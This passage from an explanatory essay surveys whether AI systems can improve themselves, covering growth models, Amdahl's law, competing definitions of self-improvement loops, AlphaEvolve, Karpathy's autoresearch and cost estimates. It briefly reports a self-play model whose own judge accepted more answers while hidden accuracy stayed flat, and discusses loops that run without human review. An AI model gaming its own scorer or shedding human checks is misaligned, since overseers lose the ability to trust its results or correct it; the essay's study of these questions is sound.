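L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find, in which case a constant number of researchers produces a falling growth rate of A. But if A is the efficiency of AI software and AI systems do all the research, the same chips supply more research labour as efficiency rises, so L is proportional to A. Ord substitutes A for L, which makes the exponent of A equal to 1 + λ − β. In the notation used above, e = λ − β.

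The semiconductor figures show why β alone is not enough. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. To keep up that pace while productivity fell 18-fold, research effort had to grow about 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors. If every doubling of transistors had doubled the research effort, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty, and progress would have accelerated. This did not happen, because more transistors did not produce more chip engineers, and new chips also need new factories. But the calculation shows that Bloom's finding is compatible with a positive e. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper on how to define and measure intelligence, likewise notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work.

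Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, and he invites his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential gains.

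One possible scale for performance is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ord notes that time horizons have grown exponentially or faster in recent years, but he doubts that even an infinite one would amount to human intelligence. The argument from performance therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale.

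Almost nobody disputes Thorstad's point about physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and better AI will eventually run into limits of matter and energy too. As with Benthall's limits, it is unclear how far away these are. Thorstad accepts that falling research productivity may not severely hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His argument is strong against growth over many orders of magnitude but weaker against a few years of much faster progress.

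### Amdahl's law and poor substitutes

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's guesses about faster researchers already implied that work which keeps its old speed caps the overall gain. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the general formula:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the accelerated part's share of the original time, and n is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose writing code takes 60% of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then goes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. After the tenfold gain, the other tasks take up 87% of the project's time, so further improvements in coding hardly help.

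Amdahl's law assumes that the tasks stay the same, but researchers can often change them, for example by spending longer choosing experiments and then running fewer. How much this helps depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well, a company with ten times as many researchers and the same chips makes much faster progress, because careful design replaces many of the trials. Otherwise, most ideas still need a trial, and the extra researchers mainly wait for the same chips. Economists have tried to measure how well labour substitutes for computing power in AI research, but so far they have no clear answer.

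Poor substitution means e changes over time. While research labour is scarce, AI systems that supply more of it can speed up progress considerably. As this labour becomes abundant, each further increase adds less, and e falls. The result could be an acceleration that later fades.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which effect is stronger in practice. They considered a future in which AI systems can do all AI research and the supply of chips stays constant, so only software improves.

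They explain the feedback with a simple model. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows if it takes more.

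Eth and Davidson summarise this as r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If we ignore duplication of effort, the exponent in the growth equation is e = 1 − 1/r.

Their main evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute, which compared gains in the efficiency of image recognition with growth in the number of researchers in the field. Epoch also analysed four other areas.

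| Area of software | Central estimate of r | Equivalent e | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | +0.29 | 0.82 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | −0.25 | 1.19 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 | +0.38 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | +0.71 | 0.61 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | +0.09 | 0.94 |

Most of these values point to acceleration, and none is close to the r = 0.5 that linear growth would require. Chess, Felten's example, is the only area where the central estimate points to a slowdown, and its e of −0.25 is still far from the −1 of linear growth.

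The estimates are too uncertain to establish that an explosion would happen. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress. The number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, since their average ability may have changed. The image-recognition data also concern the compute needed to train a system, whereas the simple model is about the compute needed to run copies of it. For language models, which matter most here, Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch, which suggested that r is at least as high as for image recognition.

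Later work has not resolved these problems. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that again fall on both sides of 1. They call the data on research inputs and outputs very imperfect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's report, models the process in more detail but relies heavily on the same estimates, so it is not independent confirmation.

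Past returns on research effort are also hard to apply to a world with a constant number of chips. Researchers in these fields had more and more computing power, which may account for part of what looks like a return on their effort. Eth and Davidson treat the limit on experiments as a serious obstacle, but reply that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips supports more of them over time.

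Eth and Davidson also show that software progress could be fast even while slowing down. If the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were only 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Over those months, the initial speed of progress can matter as much as whether it accelerates.

### The 2026 calibration

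Eth and Davidson asked what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do much of the research. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training chips. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a positive e for algorithmic efficiency.

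They express the feedback as a product of three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Research effort here combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power for experiments. The formula describes the effect of an improvement after one pass through the self-improvement loop, so one weak step can make the whole loop weak.

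Cunningham and colleagues then put rough numbers on each link:

1. *Return to research.* Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the research inputs. The ratio of the two growth rates gives a return of about 1.
2. *Capability from efficiency.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The elasticity is about 6.5, so a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
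3. *Research effort from capability.* There is almost no direct evidence for this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

Eth and Davidson's simple model has the same dividing line. If research effort rises 15% per point, it roughly doubles over 4.5 points, so the condition is that doubling efficiency must double the research done.

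To see whether the third link is that strong, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times faster with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The threshold is 15% per point, which would have required at least a ninefold gain.

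Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and engineers' labour is only one part of research effort. On these numbers, AI makes research faster, but each round of improvement adds less to the next than self-sustaining acceleration requires.

However, the result is sensitive to the inputs. Their paper also lists a newer estimate from Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research inputs still triple each year, that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the same 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return on it is lower and the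 threshold is higher.

The average of 9% may also hide an increase over time. As an illustration, if the first eight of the 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This is the main reason they cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

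Such an acceleration might not last. AI may be good at improving some parts of a system and poor at improving others. If training needs two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They add that many past algorithmic improvements worked best in very large training runs, so automated research might yield less if computing power stopped growing.

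More capable models can also increase the supply of chips, because they earn more revenue to spend on chips and data. The calibration leaves out this loop because it is slower, but including it would make acceleration easier to reach.

In a note for METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They named the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. They considered several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

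### How long each round takes

All these calculations treat improvement as continuous, although a gain must first go through a new training run. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of the loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can head towards infinity.

He argues that if each round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite too, however large the gains. To reach infinity, the loop would have to run infinitely many times in a finite period, so the rounds would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total stays finite. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so no singularity occurs.

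The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky described in his 2013 paper, shows how much delay can slow exponential growth. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same factor of 1.0006 on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

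Delay also limits growth in the case with e = +0.2. After ten doublings, when capability is about 1,000 times its starting level, the next doubling should take three months. A large training run alone can take that long. To stay on the curve, each new model would then have to be more than twice as capable as the last, and the required jump would keep growing. Progress could still be faster than exponential for some time, but it could not follow the equation to infinity.

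Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can redesign its scaffolding in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it capable. Better pretraining takes months, and a new chipmaking technology can take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would begin at today's exponential rate, speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster exponential rate once generation times could get no shorter, and finally level off.

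This makes a literal singularity less likely, but self-improvement could still be fast. Ord notes that if AI research ran ten times faster than it does with people alone, a decade of progress would take a year. Gray's doubling times of weeks require very short rounds or very large gains in each round, but not a singularity.

### What such models can settle

Growth models can show that an argument fails, such as the inference from diminishing returns to linear progress, but they cannot supply the value of e or show that it stays constant. Ord emphasises that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the returns over the entire future course of capability, but researchers can measure only the returns so far. He would treat a measured elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, but neither as conclusive. He suggests also tracking how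 the elasticity changes and how far companies can shorten the generation time.

Ord points out that in models that treat A as efficiency, the explosion is in the amount of research labour, not necessarily in intelligence. More labour would not by itself improve research judgement. These models also leave out possible improvements in the quality of AI, so they may understate the growth as well as overstate its breadth.

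Early data are also a poor guide in practice. In the four cases at the beginning of this section, capability after two years is 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 times its starting level, and current measures of AI capability are too rough to distinguish these reliably. Yet after five years, capability in the fastest case is about 30 times that in the slowest.

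## What counts as a self-improvement loop

People who disagree about whether AI has begun to improve itself often accept the same facts but define self-improvement differently. METR's researchers write in a note that everyone uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean some kind of feedback in which what models can do affects how models improve. Beyond that, the definitions vary so much that the researchers decided not to use it as a technical term.

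### Four definitions

Most current usage fits one of four definitions, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. *Any feedback.* Models help in some way to build later models. METR's researchers attribute this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, among others.
2. *A compounding speed-up.* AI makes a laboratory more productive, and the gains build on one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 460*, an issue of his newsletter, calls this the "prosaic" version.
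3. *Self-sustaining acceleration.* Progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay constant. This is the term that METR's researchers prefer.
4. *A system that designs its own successor without people.* Clark calls this the "maximalist" version. He and Marina Favaro used it as their definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

The weakest definition is too broad to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could apply to almost any technology in human history, because people have always used tools to make better tools.

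The order is only rough, because acceleration and autonomy are separate properties. A system could design its successor alone and still gain less from each round than from the one before. Progress could also keep accelerating while people chose every experiment, if AI did enough of the remaining work. Cunningham and colleagues think people often confuse the two properties, and cite Good's argument as an example. They also distinguish automation from "automatability", which means that AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost. A company might reach that point and still employ researchers, for example because regulation required it.

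### One set of facts, several verdicts

In mid-2026, Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and staff reported working several times faster with it. People still chose the goals, but a self-improvement loop clearly existed by the weakest definition. Clark thought the evidence also supported the claim that the prosaic version had started, though he did not call it conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues found in their calibration that the feedback was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's essay that "we are not there yet" with a system that designs its successor alone.

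Clark could therefore say in the same month, without contradicting himself, that self-improvement had started and that the maximalist version had not. He gave the maximalist version a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028.

People can easily slip from one definition of a self-improvement loop to another. In May, Anthropic promised to publish more about how AI tools had sped up its work, along with ideas about the implications of "potential" self-improvement. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) paraphrased this as a promise to tell the public "when the machine starts building itself". That wording suggests a single event, whereas a company can report a speed-up every quarter.

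*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that some observers see AI's growing part in research as evidence that fully automated research is on the way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects this inference because the defining feature of self-improvement, in its view, is that gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, and more AI participation does not show this by itself.

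The word "compounding" in Clark's prosaic version has the same problem. If a company adopts a tool that doubles its output, it gains once. The gain compounds only if the company uses the extra output to build a better tool, which raises output again. Merged code could increase in either case, so the increase is evidence of a speed-up but only weak evidence that the speed-up compounds.

### What improves, and who checks it

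Asking what a system improves and who checks the improvement clears up some of the confusion. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. They described how far each kind of loop is closed based on who checks the improvement.

| What improves | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour in use | 393 | An agent revises its answer or rewrites its own scaffolding |
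| The model, through training | 340 | A model trains on solutions it has generated |
| The evaluator | 318 | Researchers build a better automatic judge of answers |
| The research process | 139 | Agents propose and run experiments |
| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | 60 | A proof that some kinds of self-training degrade |

Self-improvement loops fall into three kinds, depending on how much people oversee the changes. In the most open kind, a person reviews each change. In a partly closed loop, an automatic check, such as a test suite, evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

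Nearly all the papers study what the survey calls "bounded self-refinement", meaning partly closed loops that aim at a fixed outside standard. The survey found little work on open-ended self-improvement, in which the system would also change the standard by which it judges itself. The sample does not cover the whole field, and it includes work inside AI companies only if they publish it. One person classified the papers, mostly with keyword rules.

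A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a closed loop of any published system. It ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no person involved. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs and selected what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. The system also detected that its own development score was rising without any gain on the outside test, and it stopped relying on that score.

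People still set the loop's goal and the range of changes it could try. A good leaderboard score does not show that the new model would be better at running the next round. A loop can therefore run without people even if each model does not improve the next.

### Taking the people away

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about forecasting AI, proposed a way to measure how much research still depends on people. In an April 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she imagined removing either all the people or all the AI systems from a field and considered how far its output would fall. This gives three milestones:

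- *Adequacy.* Without people, output falls but not to zero. In AI research, agents left alone with a company's chips might write mountains of bad code and still, over several years, find a slightly better training method.
- *Parity.* Losing the AI systems would slow progress more than losing the people. A company would rather give up its researchers than its agents, even if the researchers were still better at some tasks, such as choosing experiments.
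- *Supremacy.* Progress would speed up without people. Cotra compares this to chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a strong program. In AI research, a person who reviewed an agent's plan would only delay it or make it worse.

Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI, and would make 25 without AI. If it would make 2 without people, it has reached adequacy. If it would make 40 without people, it has passed parity, and if it would make more than 100, it has reached supremacy.

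The 25 units without AI correspond to a fourfold speed-up from AI, but they don't measure how much the agents would produce alone. In farming, for example, Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, yet the machines would produce nothing without people to work the farm. Reports that AI makes researchers several times faster are therefore no evidence that AI research has reached even adequacy.

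Cotra thought in April that AI had probably not reached adequacy. She expected agents working without people to get stuck within weeks, although she would not have been "totally shocked" to learn that they had already reached it. Nobody is likely to check, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely make progress. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The last step would be quick because millions of AI systems would then be doing the research that thousands of people do now. This assumes that so many systems could work productively at the same time.

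### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long worked on training models, doubts that assumption. In March 2026 he published *Lossy self-improvement* in his newsletter Interconnects. He argued that recursive self-improvement, in the sense that leads to an intelligence explosion, requires three conditions:

1. The loop is closed, so that models keep improving themselves and producing further models.
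2. The loop amplifies itself, so that each new model brings larger improvements than the last.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he thinks that friction will break all three conditions. He describes three kinds.

One argument is that AI can automate only research with narrow targets. Karpathy's autoresearch tool, for example, lets agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors. People won't necessarily find a model with a lower loss more useful. According to Lambert, over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers combine many ideas while watching many measures. Lambert also recalls that AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the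 design of models, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

Lambert also expects each additional parallel agent to add less, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions and people have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can use 30 or 40 well, and hardly anyone could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem. The final limits would be the time needed to run experiments and the intuition of the best few researchers.

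The last friction is that people allocate the resources. Experiments that now bring quick gains use less than a million dollars of computing a day, while a company's whole research budget is billions. Lambert thinks leaders will always argue over how to spend such sums and will not leave the decision entirely to AI systems. He concedes that this affects the rate of improvement only very slightly.

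He concludes that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He expects engineering and basic model research to become largely automated but doubts that this will produce new paradigms, such as models that learn continually from experience.

#### How his case differs from the one in 2017

Lambert reaches nearly the same forecast as Chollet for a similar reason. Both expect other parts of the process to hold back the part that improves. Lambert also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

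But Lambert concedes much more than Chollet did. He writes that "the models are performing self-improvement", that 2026 will feel like a huge step, and that AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. He also expects the lossy period to last only "a few years". He argues from the daily work of training language models, whereas Chollet argued from general features of minds and civilisations.

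He also disagrees with Chollet about whether human brains are a bottleneck, since he counts the intuition of a few exceptional people among the final bottlenecks. This makes his case easier to overturn, because that bottleneck would disappear if models acquired the same intuition.

#### Replies to Lambert

His third condition is too strict. Every real process has losses, and a loop with losses can still accelerate. Suppose that, without losses, each round would make the next round's percentage gain 1.5 times as large. If losses cut that factor by a fifth, to 1.2, progress would still accelerate. If they cut it by a third, to 1, progress would be exponential. Only larger losses would make progress slower than exponential. Lambert says that losses grow as companies add computing power and agents, which could eventually slow progress that much. But he does not estimate how fast losses grow,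 and a forecast of roughly linear progress requires that estimate.

In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark answer the objection that AI lacks research judgement. They say that ideas that change the whole field, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which they say Claude already does well. They argue that even if models never acquire good judgement, each researcher can steer far more work than before. They add that judgement may be one more ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires.

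This is a good answer to the claim that automation needs constant breakthroughs, though it comes from a company with an interest in the conclusion. The answer is less convincing about narrow targets, because fixing what breaks in a large model also means watching many measures at once. As for judgement, the survey by Chen and colleagues separates evaluating a proposed research direction from thinking of one. Researchers have tested twelve leading models on evaluating 1,099 research proposals, and the models were consistently too optimistic. No comparable test exists for noticing that a question is no longer worth pursuing.

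Copies of one model may not have to think alike, either. The survey mentions systems that mix different language models to escape the habits of any single one. Even a firm bottleneck can allow very fast progress, as Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold gain implied. A contributor arguing for bottlenecks in the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* estimated that tasks AI barely helps with make up at least 1% of AI R&D, which still allows a speed-up of up to 100 times.

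A reader of Lambert's essay replied that models will soon generate almost unlimited useful training data in mathematics, then programming and probably physics. That might speed up progress wherever a computer can check the answer, but it does not help much with Lambert's hardest examples, which are hard because no single check captures what developers want.

### Three hard cases

The most useful test for a self-improvement loop is whether the *improver*, meaning whatever proposes and makes the changes, gets better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call this a swap test in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, and compare the systems they produce.

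A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. If they add an optimisation that makes compiled programs 20% faster, the compiler can apply it to its own code and also become 20% faster. Compiling it again then changes nothing, because the faster copy makes the same translations. The feedback ends after one round, and people have to think of the next optimisation.

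AlphaGo Zero is harder to classify. It learned by playing against itself, and each stronger version supplied harder games, so gains in one round did help the next. No person took part once training had started, but DeepMind's engineers had written the learning method, which stayed the same throughout. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reads Yudkowsky's definition as requiring growth in the capacity to improve, not only in performance at a task. AlphaGo Zero got better at Go and at providing practice games, but no better at designing Go programs. A loop can therefore run without people and still not be recursive in the sense that concerned Good.

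The case closest to current practice is a model that helps to write its successor's training code. The help could have three results:

- The code runs faster, and the company gets the same successor earlier.
- The successor is better in general but no better at writing training code.
- The successor is better at writing training code and speeds up the next generation more than its predecessor did.

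Only the last result makes the loop stronger. All three could look the same in a company's count of AI-written code.

| Case | Any feedback | Compounding speed-up of research | Self-sustaining acceleration | Designs its successor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that compiles itself | Yes, for one round | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | No, its gains stay within Go | No | No, people designed the learning method |
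| Model that helps write training code | Yes | If its successor helps more than it did | If that feedback is strong enough | Not while people choose the goals |

Published research seldom properly tests whether a system has become better at improving itself. The audit covers 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 of these claim a better improvement procedure. Only four of the 26 compare earlier and later versions of the procedure from identical starting points on equal budgets. Only 22% of the 90 studies evaluate two or more reruns of the whole loop, so many results could reflect one lucky run.

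The score that guides a loop can also mislead. In a self-play study that the audit cites, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their hidden accuracy stayed the same.

### Have the criteria moved since 2017?

Proponents have broadened the definition of self-improvement. The older definitions that Cunningham collected describe an AI that redesigns itself, as in Bostrom's phrase "an early version of the AI could design an improved version of itself". A more modest version that Clark gave in 2026 requires only "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", even if people still make all the important decisions.

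The wider definition has the advantage that researchers can test it before general intelligence arrives, but it also lets companies announce self-improvement much earlier. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the term's spread, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account as well as many sincere beliefs, and an analyst who noticed that the latest very large funding rounds for AI startups went to ones focused on this trend. But Clark labels his two versions clearly, and Anthropic's essay keeps the strong definition, so the accusation of weakening the definition applies more to people who use the term loosely than to Clark or Anthropic.

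Sceptics have changed what they count as a self-improvement loop more than what they predict. Lambert keeps Chollet's forecast of roughly linear progress but adds a requirement for new paradigms, saying of today's models, "They're not transforming the approach." If small improvements alone made progress clearly exponential, Chollet's forecast would fail, but a sceptic who insists on new paradigms could still deny that anything important had changed. Lambert has not relied on that argument, because he also forecasts the pace of progress, though he does not say on what scale it should look linear.

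### A checklist

The conditions below separate the different claims that share this one term. For the last condition, Epoch AI has made a first attempt at a detailed list, dividing AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

| Condition | How to check it | Definitions that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Models' work goes into later models | Trace code, data and methods to the model that produced them | All four |
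| That work makes later models better, or makes them arrive sooner | Compare with what the same staff and chips achieve without AI, on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes | Compounding speed-up; self-sustaining acceleration |
| Later models are better at the research itself | Run a swap test | Compounding speed-up; self-sustaining acceleration |
| The gain recurs | Repeat the swap test over several generations, and rerun the loop where this is affordable | Compounding speed-up; self-sustaining acceleration |
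| Progress keeps accelerating without more chips or staff | Subtract the effect of growing inputs from the measured pace | Self-sustaining acceleration |
| No step needs people | Estimate what would happen if they left, task by task | Designing a successor alone |

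## Algorithm improvements found by AI systems

AI systems have found improvements to the software that trains AI models, and Google uses some of them. This meets the weakest definition of a self-improvement loop. The sceptics doubted a stronger claim, that such gains would be large and keep coming. A few measurements now provide some evidence about that claim.

### How evolutionary code search works

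The best-documented system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The company had earlier built AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply matrices through reinforcement learning, and FunSearch, which used a language model to evolve one short function at a time. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that imitates natural selection:

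1. A person writes a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also supplies a scorer, a piece of code that runs any candidate program and returns a number for how good it is.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with some other past programs for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes edits to the parent. Google used a fast Gemini model to produce many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.
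4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through the scorer. It can start with small, cheap tests and give the expensive ones only to programs that do well.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score. Good programs become parents in later rounds, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

Most proposals can fail without harm because the scorer rejects them, so the loop can run for thousands of rounds without a person checking each one.

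Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed. Results got worse when every prompt started from the original program instead of an evolved one, or when the system used only a small language model. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models and needed millions of proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands and improves as its language model improves. A self-improvement loop requires, among other things, this link between better models and better search.

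AlphaEvolve's search can also find results that experts have long missed. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, while the best comparable earlier method, from 1969, needs 49. Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

### What Google gained

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, in this case matrix multiplication. This kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes. The other half served to check that the rule worked more generally.

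The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had needed several months for such work.

AlphaEvolve also found a formula of a few lines that better matches jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The match matters because a machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are half idle. Google tested the formula in a simulator and then deployed it in all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve made a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models, 32% faster in one configuration. It also simplified a chip circuit, but this mattered less because Google's other design tools independently found the same simplification.

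The 23% kernel speedup cut the kernel's running time by about 19%, since 1/1.23 is about 0.81. If this saved 1% of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore save only about 5%, as Amdahl's law implies. This supports Chollet's claim that when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks.

But this limit applies to one kernel, and Google can move the search to the next slow part. If every part of training became 23% faster, the total time would fall by 19%. The size of the gains matters more. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that pace, ordinary progress delivers a 1% gain about every three days, and matching a year's progress would take about 110 such gains. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that each round of feedback took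 months. Saving engineers' time may matter more than these gains, if the engineers spend it on work that AlphaEvolve can't do.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's AI chips. The system also found better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data, in two days instead of months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it does not show whether the feedback into Gemini has become stronger. Google DeepMind also chose which of its own successes to include.

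### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy showed that a single coding agent could do something similar with a simple setup. His system, autoresearch, gives the agent one file of training code for a small language model and one number to improve. Each experiment has a fixed time limit of about five minutes on one chip (Cunningham and Shetty, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, 2026).

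According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), an AI agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 helpful changes. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. It is encouraging that the changes carried over, because companies also test ideas on small models first, but the larger model was still small.

The changes were modest. Several adjusted numerical settings, and some only changed the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. A new seed can improve a score by luck. Karpathy said the agent's work was not yet "novel, ground-breaking 'research'", but he had not found these adjustments himself, and their benefits accumulated.

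Critics of autoresearch replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. Kahn points out that AutoML systems mostly try random or evolutionary variations, whereas a language model can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy called the older search methods "totally useless by comparison". But autoresearch is not recursive, because the agent improves a different and much less capable model and is no better at research afterwards.

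Karpathy expects every leading AI company to run such loops with many agents, and he called the remaining work "just engineering". His training code had 630 lines, while the code behind a leading model is far larger. It is also hard to judge cost-effectiveness from the 11% gain without knowing what people would have achieved for the same money.

### What a one-percent speed-up costs

METR (2026) published such a comparison in July. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

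METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six records, which together produced a 9.8% speed-up. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every record from its code, then raised these estimates to match what the contributors remembered. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

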